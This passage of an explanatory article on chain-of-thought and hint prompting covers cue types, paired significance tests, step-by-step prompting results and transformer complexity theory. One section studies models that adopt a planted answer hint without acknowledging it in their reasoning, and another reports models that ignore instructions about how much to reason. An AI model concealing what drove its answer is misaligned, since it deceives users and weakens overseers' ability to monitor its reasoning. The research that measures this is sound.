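# Chain-of-thought and hint prompting in language models: when stated cues improve reasoning and when they are ignored

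## What is a stated cue, and how is its effect measured?

Chain-of-thought prompting and hint prompting are ways to improve a language model's answers by changing the prompt rather than the model. A *stated cue* is anything a person adds to a prompt to steer how the model answers, such as an instruction to reason step by step, the branch of mathematics a problem belongs to, a procedure to follow, or somebody's guess at the answer. Some cues help, some have no effect and some mislead, and telling these cases apart takes more than comparing the model's scores with and without the cue.

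A language model takes in a prompt and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_0 is the prompt, M is the model, and ⊕ means "attach the new token to the end". Only the text carries information from one round to the next. And because each token is normally a random draw, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

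A *chain of thought* (CoT) is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. This person could solve a long problem by leaving intermediate results on the board. They might also do several sums in their head and write down only the last, so the board would not show all of their work.

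An ordinary chat model usually has to be prompted to write out its reasoning, and the first chain-of-thought results came from asking for it or showing the model solved examples. A *reasoning model* writes a long chain of thought without being asked, because its developers trained it to. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the usual training method: the model attempts problems in mathematics and code, a program checks the answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts with correct answers.

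Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, points out that a model's working is text, separated from its reply only by special markers. In OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS models, even the "reasoning effort" setting that developers can adjust is one line in the standing instructions at the top of the prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". In those models at least, the setting is therefore a stated cue. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers that covers GPT-5.5, effort runs from "none" to "xhigh", and the hidden working can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Developers can request a summary of this working but never see the raw text, so if a model admits there to using a hint, they may not find out.

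### Five kinds of cue

In how many ways can you put 10 identical coins into 4 numbered boxes so that no box is empty? The answer is 84. Here is the same question with five different cues.

| Kind of cue | Example | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to reason | "Think step by step before you answer." | A request for written working, and nothing about the problem |
| Topic label | "This is a combinatorics problem." | The subject area |
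| Method hint | "Use stars and bars." | A relevant technique (placing dividers in a row of objects), but not the answer |
| Full procedure or demonstration | "Put the coins in a row. Choose 3 of the 9 gaps between them for dividers. Count the choices." | Every step; a demonstration does the same job with a similar problem, already solved |
| Answer hint | "A maths professor thinks the answer is 286." | A particular answer, in this case a wrong one |

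(The number 286 is what you get if boxes may stay empty, so it is a tempting mistake.)

Hint types are not always easy to tell apart. "This is a stars-and-bars problem" is phrased like a topic label, but it names the technique, so it belongs with the method hints. Answer hints can also be much less direct than a professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used three forms: a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours some option, a line of metadata containing the option, and a pattern of black squares. For the squares, they marked the correct option in several solved examples, then put the same mark beside the option they wanted to suggest in the real question, without any sentence recommending it.

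A more detailed cue is not obviously better. OpenAI advises developers to give its reasoning models a clear goal, firm constraints and an output format "without prescribing every intermediate step", which amounts to advice against full procedures. This is a vendor's rule of thumb for its own models, and whether it holds for a given model and task has to be measured.

### The same questions, with and without

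The basic experiment is a paired test. A researcher asks the model a fixed set of questions with and without the cue, keeps everything else the same, and compares the results question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the statistics for comparing two models on the same questions, and these apply directly to one model under two prompts.

An invented example shows why the pairing matters. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 120 right, or 60%. With a method hint added it gets 132 right, or 66%. Lined up question by question, the results look like this:

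| | Right with the hint | Wrong with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the hint | 112 | 8 |
| Wrong without the hint | 20 | 60 |

The hint corrected 20 of the 200 answers and made 8 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 6 percentage points, (20 − 8)/200. The net gain doesn't show either count. The model now correctly answers a quarter of the questions it used to miss, but it misses one in fifteen of those it used to get right, which could be serious for someone whose questions resemble those eight.

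Is the gain real, or luck? The 172 questions with the same result under both prompts have nothing to say about that, so the test drops them. If the hint had no effect on accuracy, each of the remaining 28 would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like 28 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 20 or more fixes is then about 0.018. A split at least as lopsided in the other direction would have been equally surprising, so the figure doubles:

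p = 2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,8)] / 2^28 ≈ 0.036

Here C(28,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 28. This is the exact sign test, also called the exact McNemar test when applied to right-or-wrong answers. The p-value is the probability, about 3.6%, that a hint with no effect on accuracy would produce a split at least this uneven, not the probability that the hint is useless.

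Treating the two percentages as scores on two unrelated sets of 200 questions would lead to a different conclusion. The standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) would be about 4.8 points, and a gap of 6 points would not be statistically significant (p around 0.21). Pairing the answers by question cuts the standard error to about 2.6 points, because questions that are easy or hard under both prompts cancel out. Even so, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 11 points, so the hint probably helps, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

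The same 6 points could also have come from very different hints:

| Fixed | Broken | Net gain | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 6 points | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 points | 0.036 |
| 50 | 38 | 6 points | about 0.24 |

The first of these is a safe improvement. The third changes the outcome on 88 of 200 questions, but there is little reason to think it helps.

An overall gain in accuracy can also hide new errors in real experiments. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), models translated reasoning problems into a formal language for a solver. In one condition, the model then reviewed and repaired its own translation. This self-review raised accuracy by about 4 points on average compared with no repair, but it also broke 11.8% of the translations that had been correct. The paper's own method, which replaced the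 model's judgment with fixed checks, broke 1.3%.

A large gap on a small test can be due to chance. *PriorProof* (2026) compared two ways to judge which of two proofs is more novel. Of 76 pairs, only the language model was right on 15, and only the competing measure was right on 8. The model's lead of about 9 points is bigger than the one in the invented example, but the exact test gives p = 0.210.

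### Where the noise comes from

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since a different set of equally good questions would have given a different score. Prediction noise comes from the model, which can answer the same question differently each time. Using more questions reduces both kinds. Asking the same questions several times and averaging the scores reduces only prediction noise, but Wang found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons.

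A careful experimenter samples each question several times under each prompt and compares the average scores. Miller calculates the benefit for a simple case in which question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. With K answers per question, the variance of a model's measured score falls to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its single-answer value. Two answers remove a third of the variance and four remove half. No number of repeats can remove more than two thirds, because the noise from the choice of questions remains. Repeats also do not count as extra questions. If 200 questions are each asked five times, treating the thousand answers as independent makes the result look far more certain than it is.

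Wang shows how pairing and averaging reduce the gap needed for statistical significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. An unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing lowers that to 8, and also averaging over several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Many claimed effects of prompt wording are this size, so whether a cue appears to work can depend on the design of the test.

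Most systems have a temperature setting that controls how random each token choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness, unless the model at zero temperature is the thing under study. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can convert prediction noise, which averaging would remove, into data noise, which averaging cannot remove.

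Because of prediction noise, a model given the same plain prompt twice, with no cue either time, will change some of its answers. These accidental flips go both ways and tend to cancel in the average, so they make an estimate of improvement less precise without biasing it. But every flip adds one to a count of changed answers, so that count needs to be compared with the count from two runs of the same prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model. If 15 answers out of 200 differ between two runs of the plain prompt, then a cue that appears to change 18 has had very little effect.

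Related questions and repeated testing can also make a result look more certain than it is. If the 200 questions are really 50 problems in four wordings each, they carry less information than 200 separate problems. On one reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. A researcher who tries ten useless cues has about a 30% chance that at least one reaches p = 0.036 by luck, if the ten results are independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, comes with a re-analysis of a public comparison of models. After correction for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

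The 0.05 threshold is only a convention. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions, for which a common approximation gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054. The difference between those p-values should not change anyone's conclusion. It is more useful to calculate beforehand how many questions the test needs. By Kotawala's formula, an experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect like the one in the invented example should use about 300 questions, not 200.

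### Changed, improved, admitted

A cue can be measured by whether it changes the answer, whether it improves the answer, and whether the model's output mentions this influence. People often confuse these measures, but a cue can score high on one and low on the others.

In the invented example, 28 answers went from wrong to right or the reverse. Suppose the model also switched from one wrong answer to another on 15 of the 60 questions it missed both times. Then 43 answers changed, but the net improvement is still 12, so accuracy alone would not show those 15 switches.

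Answer hints produce the largest gap between how many answers a cue changes and how many it improves. Zaman and Srivastava first record the model's answer without a hint, then suggest one of the other options at random. If the first answer was correct, switching to the suggested option makes it wrong, so a hint like this may change many answers but improve very few.

To measure whether a model acknowledges a hint's influence, Zaman and Srivastava look only at cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, since the hint plausibly made a difference there. The *acknowledgement rate* is the share of these cases in which the chain of thought mentions the hint as an influence. A bare mention is not enough, because a model may work out an answer by itself and note at the end that the professor cited in the hint agrees.

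Whether a low acknowledgement rate is evidence of dishonest reasoning depends on two properties that are easy to confuse. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. They argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so loses something. *Completeness* is the degree to which the reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer. In the example of the coins and the professor who favours 286, the model might give that answer with a chain of thought that applies the formula allowing empty boxes and never mentions the professor. If the hint nudged the model towards the formula, and the formula then produced the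 answer, the text is faithful as far as it goes, but incomplete. If the hint settled the answer and the formula played no part, the text is unfaithful. The text is the same in both cases, so reading it more closely will not show which one occurred.

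## Does asking for step-by-step reasoning still help?

The request to reason step by step is the best-known stated cue. In 2022, it could take a model from failing most school arithmetic problems to solving most of them. Developers have since trained their models to reason without being asked, and on those models the request raises accuracy by a few points at best and sometimes lowers it by a few.

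### The gains of 2022

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used examples of reasoning rather than an instruction to reason. Their arithmetic prompt contained eight demonstrations, each with a question, a few sentences of working and an answer, followed by the new question. The comparison prompt left out the working. In one demonstration, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the working shows that 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The new question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the demonstrations gave only answers. When they included working, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and reached the correct answer, 9.

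"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested step-by-step prompting on five families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. It used five sets of maths word problems, along with tests of commonsense and symbol manipulation. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. But the gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical working and did worse than when they gave only an answer. On problems that need a single operation, the effect was tiny or negative.

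The exact wording of the demonstrations mattered less. Three people independently wrote the reasoning steps, and every version beat the answers-only prompt by a wide margin. Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains of thought that ended in a correct answer and found the reasoning sound in all but two.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then showed that a model could do much of this without demonstrations. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then fed the model's response back to it with a second prompt asking for the final answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, went from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

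Demonstrations with working did even better than the one generic sentence, reaching 48.7% on GSM8K with text-davinci-002. Eight demonstrations that showed only answers reached 15.6%, far below the generic sentence. For PaLM, Kojima and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues' results of 17.9% with answers alone and 56.9% with working.

Some of the other gains in the paper depend heavily on the baseline. Kojima and colleagues ran 11 of their 12 tests with two wordings of the prompt that extracts the final answer. One wording suited the question's format, and the other was "The answer is".

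| Task | Format-specific wording, plain prompt → step by step | "The answer is", plain prompt → step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 10.4% → 40.7% | 12.5% → 40.5% |
| Coin Flip (is the coin still heads up?) | 12.8% → 91.4% | 53.8% → 87.8% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, general knowledge) | 12.7% → 54.8% | 54.3% → 52.3% |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 68.8% → 64.6% | 72.6% → 64.0% |

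StrategyQA shows a large gain in the first column of results and a small loss in the second. The plain prompt's 12.7% in the first column is far worse than guessing on yes/no questions, so presumably it often failed to produce a usable yes or no, and the step-by-step prompt fixed that. The gain on GSM8K is about the same size under both wordings. Kojima and colleagues rightly concluded from the whole table that the step-by-step prompt helped with arithmetic and symbolic tasks but not with commonsense ones.

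### Mostly mathematics

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found the same split as the early work. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with prompts for a direct answer, with 1,218 comparisons in total. On average, chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

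Sprague and colleagues do not count even that 0.7 gain as a win for chain of thought, because it uses much more computation than a direct answer. A fair comparison would allow direct answering the same amount of computation, for instance by having the model answer several versions of the prompt and combining the results.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" also tested 14 models on 20 datasets, because a survey only covers the tasks that earlier researchers chose. The results followed the same pattern as the survey. Gains from step-by-step reasoning reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder competition-style problems, while questions about commonsense, language understanding and reading showed little or no difference. As much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects, came from questions where an equals sign appeared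 in the question or in the model's output.

A problem counts as "symbolic" here if it translates naturally into an agreed formal system. "12 × 4" qualifies, but a question about where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup does not, although answering it surely takes some reasoning. Problems in between, such as murder mysteries that depend on motive, means and opportunity, showed moderate gains. So asking for step-by-step reasoning helped when there was something to calculate or derive, but not simply because a problem was hard or needed thought.

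### Twenty-five tries at each question

All of these scores are averages over questions, and most come from a single answer to each. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times under each of three prompts. One said "Think step by step", another told the model to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", and the third added neither instruction.

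In a test of five models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised the average score over the direct prompt by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant.

The results were much worse when a question counted only if the model got it right on all 25 tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1 percentage points, or 20 of the 198 questions, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The other three models scored lower, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the largest gain in average score. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2 points, or 34 questions.

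Step-by-step reasoning can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less consistent on easy questions. Suppose a model is asked one easy and one hard question 25 times each. Answering directly, it gets the easy one right all 25 times and the hard one 5 times. With step-by-step reasoning, it gets the easy one right 23 times and the hard one 15 times. Its average has risen from 60% to 76%, but it no longer gets either question right every time. A long chain of thought randomly samples hundreds of tokens, while a direct answer samples only a few, so the model has more chances to make a mistake on an easy question. A student asking a hard question once should want the higher average, but a company that runs the same routine check thousands of times may care more about getting the easy question right every time.

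The choice of baseline matters here, as it did in 2022. The gains of 4 to 14 points come from a comparison with a prompt that forbids reasoning. Without that instruction, many of the models wrote out some reasoning anyway, and Meincke and colleagues report that explicitly asking those models for it had little effect. For those models, the gains mostly reflect the harm done by "just provide the answer".

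Reasoning models gained less from step-by-step prompting, even compared with the direct prompt. The average score rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of questions Gemini 2.5 Flash got right on all 25 tries also fell by 26 (13.1 points), and the number it got right on at least 90% of tries fell by 14 (7.1 points). The only notable improvement on stricter counts like these was for o4-mini, which got 11 more questions right in a majority of tries.

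Step-by-step answers took 20% to 80% longer than direct answers on the reasoning models, typically adding 10 to 20 seconds. On the other models they took 35% to 600% longer, but this added only 5 to 15 seconds because direct answers were so quick.

This result comes from one test of graduate-level science questions, on models now well over a year old. Other wordings of the request made a negligible difference, so a better phrase probably would not have helped.

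### When reasoning lowers accuracy

A few points lost by one model could be an accident of the test. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for large losses, which they expected on tasks that people do worse when they have to put their thinking into words. They took six such tasks from psychology, scaled them up, and gave them to models with and without chain of thought. Chain of thought clearly lowered performance on three of them.

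The first task uses an artificial grammar. The model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules, and must judge whether a new string follows them too. People can learn such patterns without being able to state them. In the second task, which tests face recognition, the model sees a photo of a face and picks the same person from five candidates who all fit the same verbal description. In the third, the model learns to sort ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicts the class 80% of the time, while the licence plate identifies each vehicle exactly. Reasoning draws people towards the rule with exceptions, though they would do better to memorise the plates.

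| Task and measure | Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar, accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Face recognition, accuracy (guessing gives 20%) | GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
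| Vehicles, passes needed to learn all ten | GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

With chain of thought, GPT-4o stopped improving at about eight in ten vehicles correctly classified, the score it would get by following the rule and ignoring its exceptions. Firmly instructing it to match licence plates removed the loss. So the model could do the task while reasoning, but it needed to be told which method to use, and "think step by step" doesn't specify one.

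The most quoted number from the paper is a 36.3-point drop on the grammar task for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Liu and colleagues could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they compared its score of 57.7% with the 94.0% that GPT-4o scored on the same 440 problems when answering directly. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so the 23-point drop within GPT-4o is better evidence.

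The psychological findings did not hold for models on the other three tasks. Reasoning makes untrained people worse at spotting a certain kind of logical contradiction, but it raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% on one version of that task. Reasoning mostly helped models choose between apartments with 80 features each, too many for a person to remember, because the models could go back to the list and add up the pros and cons. It made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water.

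Human failure is a much better guide than chance to where step-by-step reasoning hurts models. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples of 50 comparisons each from Sprague and colleagues' data, and no sample had a greater average loss than the six tasks Liu and colleagues had chosen. Because they chose those tasks to find failures, the results show how large a loss can be, but not how often an ordinary user will encounter one.

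Later work finds losses in newer models as well. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level tasks such as recognising palindromes, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% with its reasoning mode off and 88.6% with it on, when the prompt included four demonstrations. Reasoning made roughly 27 right answers wrong for each wrong answer it fixed (paired odds ratio 27.5). The mode made essentially no difference for Gemma4-31B. On commonsense questions in *BrainBench* (2026), extra reasoning helped with working out what a speaker really means but hurt on some trick questions where the first answer was already right.

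*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that longer reasoning is associated with failure on tasks about what other people know and believe. Capping the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that the extra text causes some of the harm, and that the pattern isn't only due to hard questions leading to both long reasoning and wrong answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that in general accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning grows longer.

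Disrupting a model's intuitions is sometimes desirable. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the grammar result and finds that reasoning also disrupts the learned associations behind social bias, but only selectively.

### Telling a model not to reason

Models often fail to follow instructions to reason less, so such instructions are an unreliable remedy when reasoning is useless or harmful. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models: GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. They turned off each model's reasoning mode (or, for Gemini, set it to the lowest level, "minimal") and added instructions of increasing strength. A mild one allowed a short lead-in but no explanation. The strict one read "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." Finally, for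 four of the models, they wrote the start of the reply, up to the point where the answer belongs, so that the model had to begin with its answer.

To detect reasoning, the researchers examined the text before the final answer. If there was none, the output counted as fully compliant. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 was given the question and the text and judged whether the text contained an actual inference, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. Restating the question or writing "The answer is" did not count. Five human annotators labelled a sample of 600 outputs and agreed with GPT-5.5 98.8% of the time on average. Because the method examines only what the model writes, it cannot rule out computation inside the model that does not appear in the output.

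| Answer format (benchmarks) | Answers with visible reasoning: mode off → strict instruction | Accuracy: mode off → model forced to answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (BoolQ, StrategyQA) | 5.2% → 0.1% | 83.9% → 74.7% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU, MMLU-Pro) | 45.6% → 5.4% | 77.7% → 59.9% |
| Open-ended (GSM8K, MATH) | 99.7% → 62.0% | 83.8% → 32.8% |

Turning reasoning mode off barely affected open-ended questions, because the models put their working in the ordinary reply instead. Even with the strict instruction, 62% of those answers contained visible reasoning. Where the instruction did suppress reasoning, average accuracy on open-ended questions fell by about 15 points across the five models whose reasoning mode switches off completely. Yes/no accuracy stayed at around 85%, and multiple-choice accuracy changed only modestly.

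This result may be due to subject matter rather than answer format, although Lei and colleagues mostly attribute it to format. Both of the open-ended benchmarks are maths and neither of the yes/no ones is, so the losses fall where Sprague and colleagues would have predicted from the subject alone.

Lei and colleagues tried to separate the effects of format and subject matter. They rewrote the same numerical questions in three formats and gave them to Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. Visible reasoning appeared in 87% of the multiple-choice answers, 90% of the answers where the model had to produce the number itself, and only 37% of those where it had to say whether a proposed number was correct. Format therefore affects how much a model writes, but the experiment did not add the strict instruction, so it doesn't show whether format or subject matter explains the 15 points.

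With the reasoning mode off, adding the old prompt "Think step by step" still brought back visible reasoning in most of the models in this study. The main exception was GPT-5.4, which usually kept giving bare answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Prompting gives no better control over the content of reasoning than over its amount. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that the reasoning models it tested mostly failed to follow instructions about how to word their reasoning.

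### What OpenAI tells developers

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written when o3 and o4-mini were its main reasoning models, advises developers to avoid chain-of-thought prompts. The guide says these prompts are unnecessary because the models already reason internally, and that using them "can sometimes hinder" performance. It also suggests trying a prompt without examples first. The guide gives no measurements to support this advice, but the small and mixed effects in the Wharton study are broadly consistent with it.

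For later models, the advice shifts from whether to ask for steps to whether to prescribe them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against prescribing every step unless "the exact path matters". It explains that older prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models needed the help, and that the same detail can now make answers mechanical or narrow the model's search for a solution. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* no longer covers the subject. Its sample prompts address initiative, writing style, delegation and testing, and none of them asks the model to reason step by step.

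Developers now use the effort setting, rather than a step-by-step prompt, to control how much a model reasons. OpenAI's current guide lists levels up to "max" and advises using the second-highest, "xhigh", only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject any request that sets effort to "none", so developers can no longer measure what reasoning adds to these models by switching it off. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with o1-preview. The nearest substitute is to compare low effort with high effort.

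## Why can written steps help, and does their content matter?

Written steps let a language model feed a result back into its input, so it can do more calculations in sequence than its layers allow in a single pass. They may also help by connecting facts that never appeared together in the training text. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers found models that did nearly as well with invalid reasoning, random labels or irrelevant instructions in the prompt, and some small models that solved problems with the help of a row of dots. These findings seem at odds with both explanations, which imply that the content of the steps should matter.

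### One pass through the layers

Today's leading language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, using the lists that the layer below computed for that token and all earlier tokens. After the top layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token.

Within one pass, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. A model with 50 layers can therefore do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but only about 50 rounds that build on each other. A longer prompt adds more parallel calculations but doesn't increase the number of rounds.

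Writing a token gets around this, because once "6" is in the text, the bottom layer can use it in the next pass. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the model's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the chain of thought.

### Swapping books on a shelf

Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order A B C D E, and someone makes six swaps. Which book ends up first?

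| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 1 and 5 | A E B D C |
| 4 and 5 | A E B C D |
| 1 and 2 | E A B C D |

Each row depends only on the row above and one swap. Five books have 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so a lookup table with 1,200 entries covers every step. A model that writes out the rows can handle a thousand swaps as easily as six, as long as it makes no mistakes.

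A model that has to answer at once must do everything within its layers. At one swap per layer, 50 layers would run out after 50 swaps. It is quicker to merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at the same time, then merge the pairs, and so on. Six swaps take three rounds this way, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but it does grow, so for any fixed number of layers some list of swaps is too long for this method. (Five is the smallest number of books for which this matters. With four or fewer, there are shortcuts that need only a fixed number of layers.)

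### What the theorems establish

The theorems rest on the assumption that no method can track five books in a fixed number of layers. In complexity theory, TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if the circuits can take majority votes and their size grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in the pairing method. Tracking the books is one of the hardest problems in NC1, so it has a fixed-depth solution only if the two classes are the same. Complexity theorists generally believe that they differ.

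Earlier work had shown that transformers that answer immediately can only solve problems in TC0. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the computational power added by written steps depends on the number of steps allowed for an input of n tokens.

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0, so not the order of the books |
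| About log n | Only problems solvable with a very small working memory, so still not whether a route exists between two towns on a map of one-way roads |
| About n | The order of the books, and any other process with a fixed number of possible states |
| About n² | Also the one-way roads problem |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

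The "not" entries depend on conjectures like the one about TC0 and NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps, so a few extra words before the answer may add little on very long inputs.

The proofs of what a transformer can and cannot do all assume numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the total text length. The proofs of what it can do also assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a layer draws on earlier tokens. In this form, each attention head gives equal weight to the best-matching tokens and none to the rest. These proofs also exclude the current token from attention and slightly generalise the usual way of rescaling numbers between layers.

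The main proof makes a transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each written token records one step of the machine. To find out which symbol is under the machine's head, the transformer adds up all the head's past moves to get its position, then looks for the last time the head was there. But attention computes averages, not sums. A position of 3 comes out as 3/10 at the tenth token and 3/20 at the twentieth, so the two don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a function that they call the layer-norm hash:

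φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2(x² + y²))

The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) point in the same direction, and φ keeps only the direction, so it maps both to the same vector. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the original positions were equal. An attention head can therefore use φ to look up the right earlier token.

Feng and colleagues studied school mathematics more directly, using arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations over whole numbers modulo a prime to avoid rounding. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer all such problems without writing out steps, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's length. But a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can write out correct working for arithmetic expressions of any length, and four layers are enough for the equations. Answering without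 steps fails because too many operations must be done in sequence, rather than because of their total number.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for transformers that use numbers of fixed precision. It shows that T written steps are enough to work through any logic circuit with T gates, one gate per step. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) groups this work with results on problems that would otherwise need the number of layers to grow in proportion to the problem's length. A recent overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), reports the same broad division across the field. Known results tend to place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0, while transformers with an unlimited chain can simulate any Turing machine.

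These theorems describe what a network with suitable weights could compute. The proofs set the weights by hand, so they don't show that training would find them or that a trained model uses its written steps in this way. Feng and colleagues found some evidence that training can succeed when they trained transformers on four tasks: arithmetic, equations, finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list, and counting the edits that turn one string into another. Models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Models trained on step-by-step solutions learned all four tasks and could handle longer inputs than those in their training data. But these models had seen many worked solutions to exactly the task they were tested on, which is much easier than learning to reason from general text.

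The limits also apply only to problems that are long enough. GPT-3 had 96 layers, and a GSM8K problem typically takes between two and eight steps, so a shortage of layers can't be the whole reason step-by-step prompts helped so much with school maths in 2022. The models may not have learned to do several steps within one pass.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before the model writes a token. If the number of loops is fixed, the theorems still apply, with a larger effective number of layers. They would not apply if a model could loop for as long as a problem required.

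### Facts that never appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, offered a statistical explanation that does not depend on layers. Suppose one training document says a museum is in a certain town, and another says the town lies on a certain river, but no document mentions the museum and the river together. A model asked for the river nearest the museum has not been trained on that pair. If it writes the name of the town first, each step links two things that appeared together in its training data.

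In terms of probability,

P(river | museum) = Σ P(river | town) × P(town | museum)

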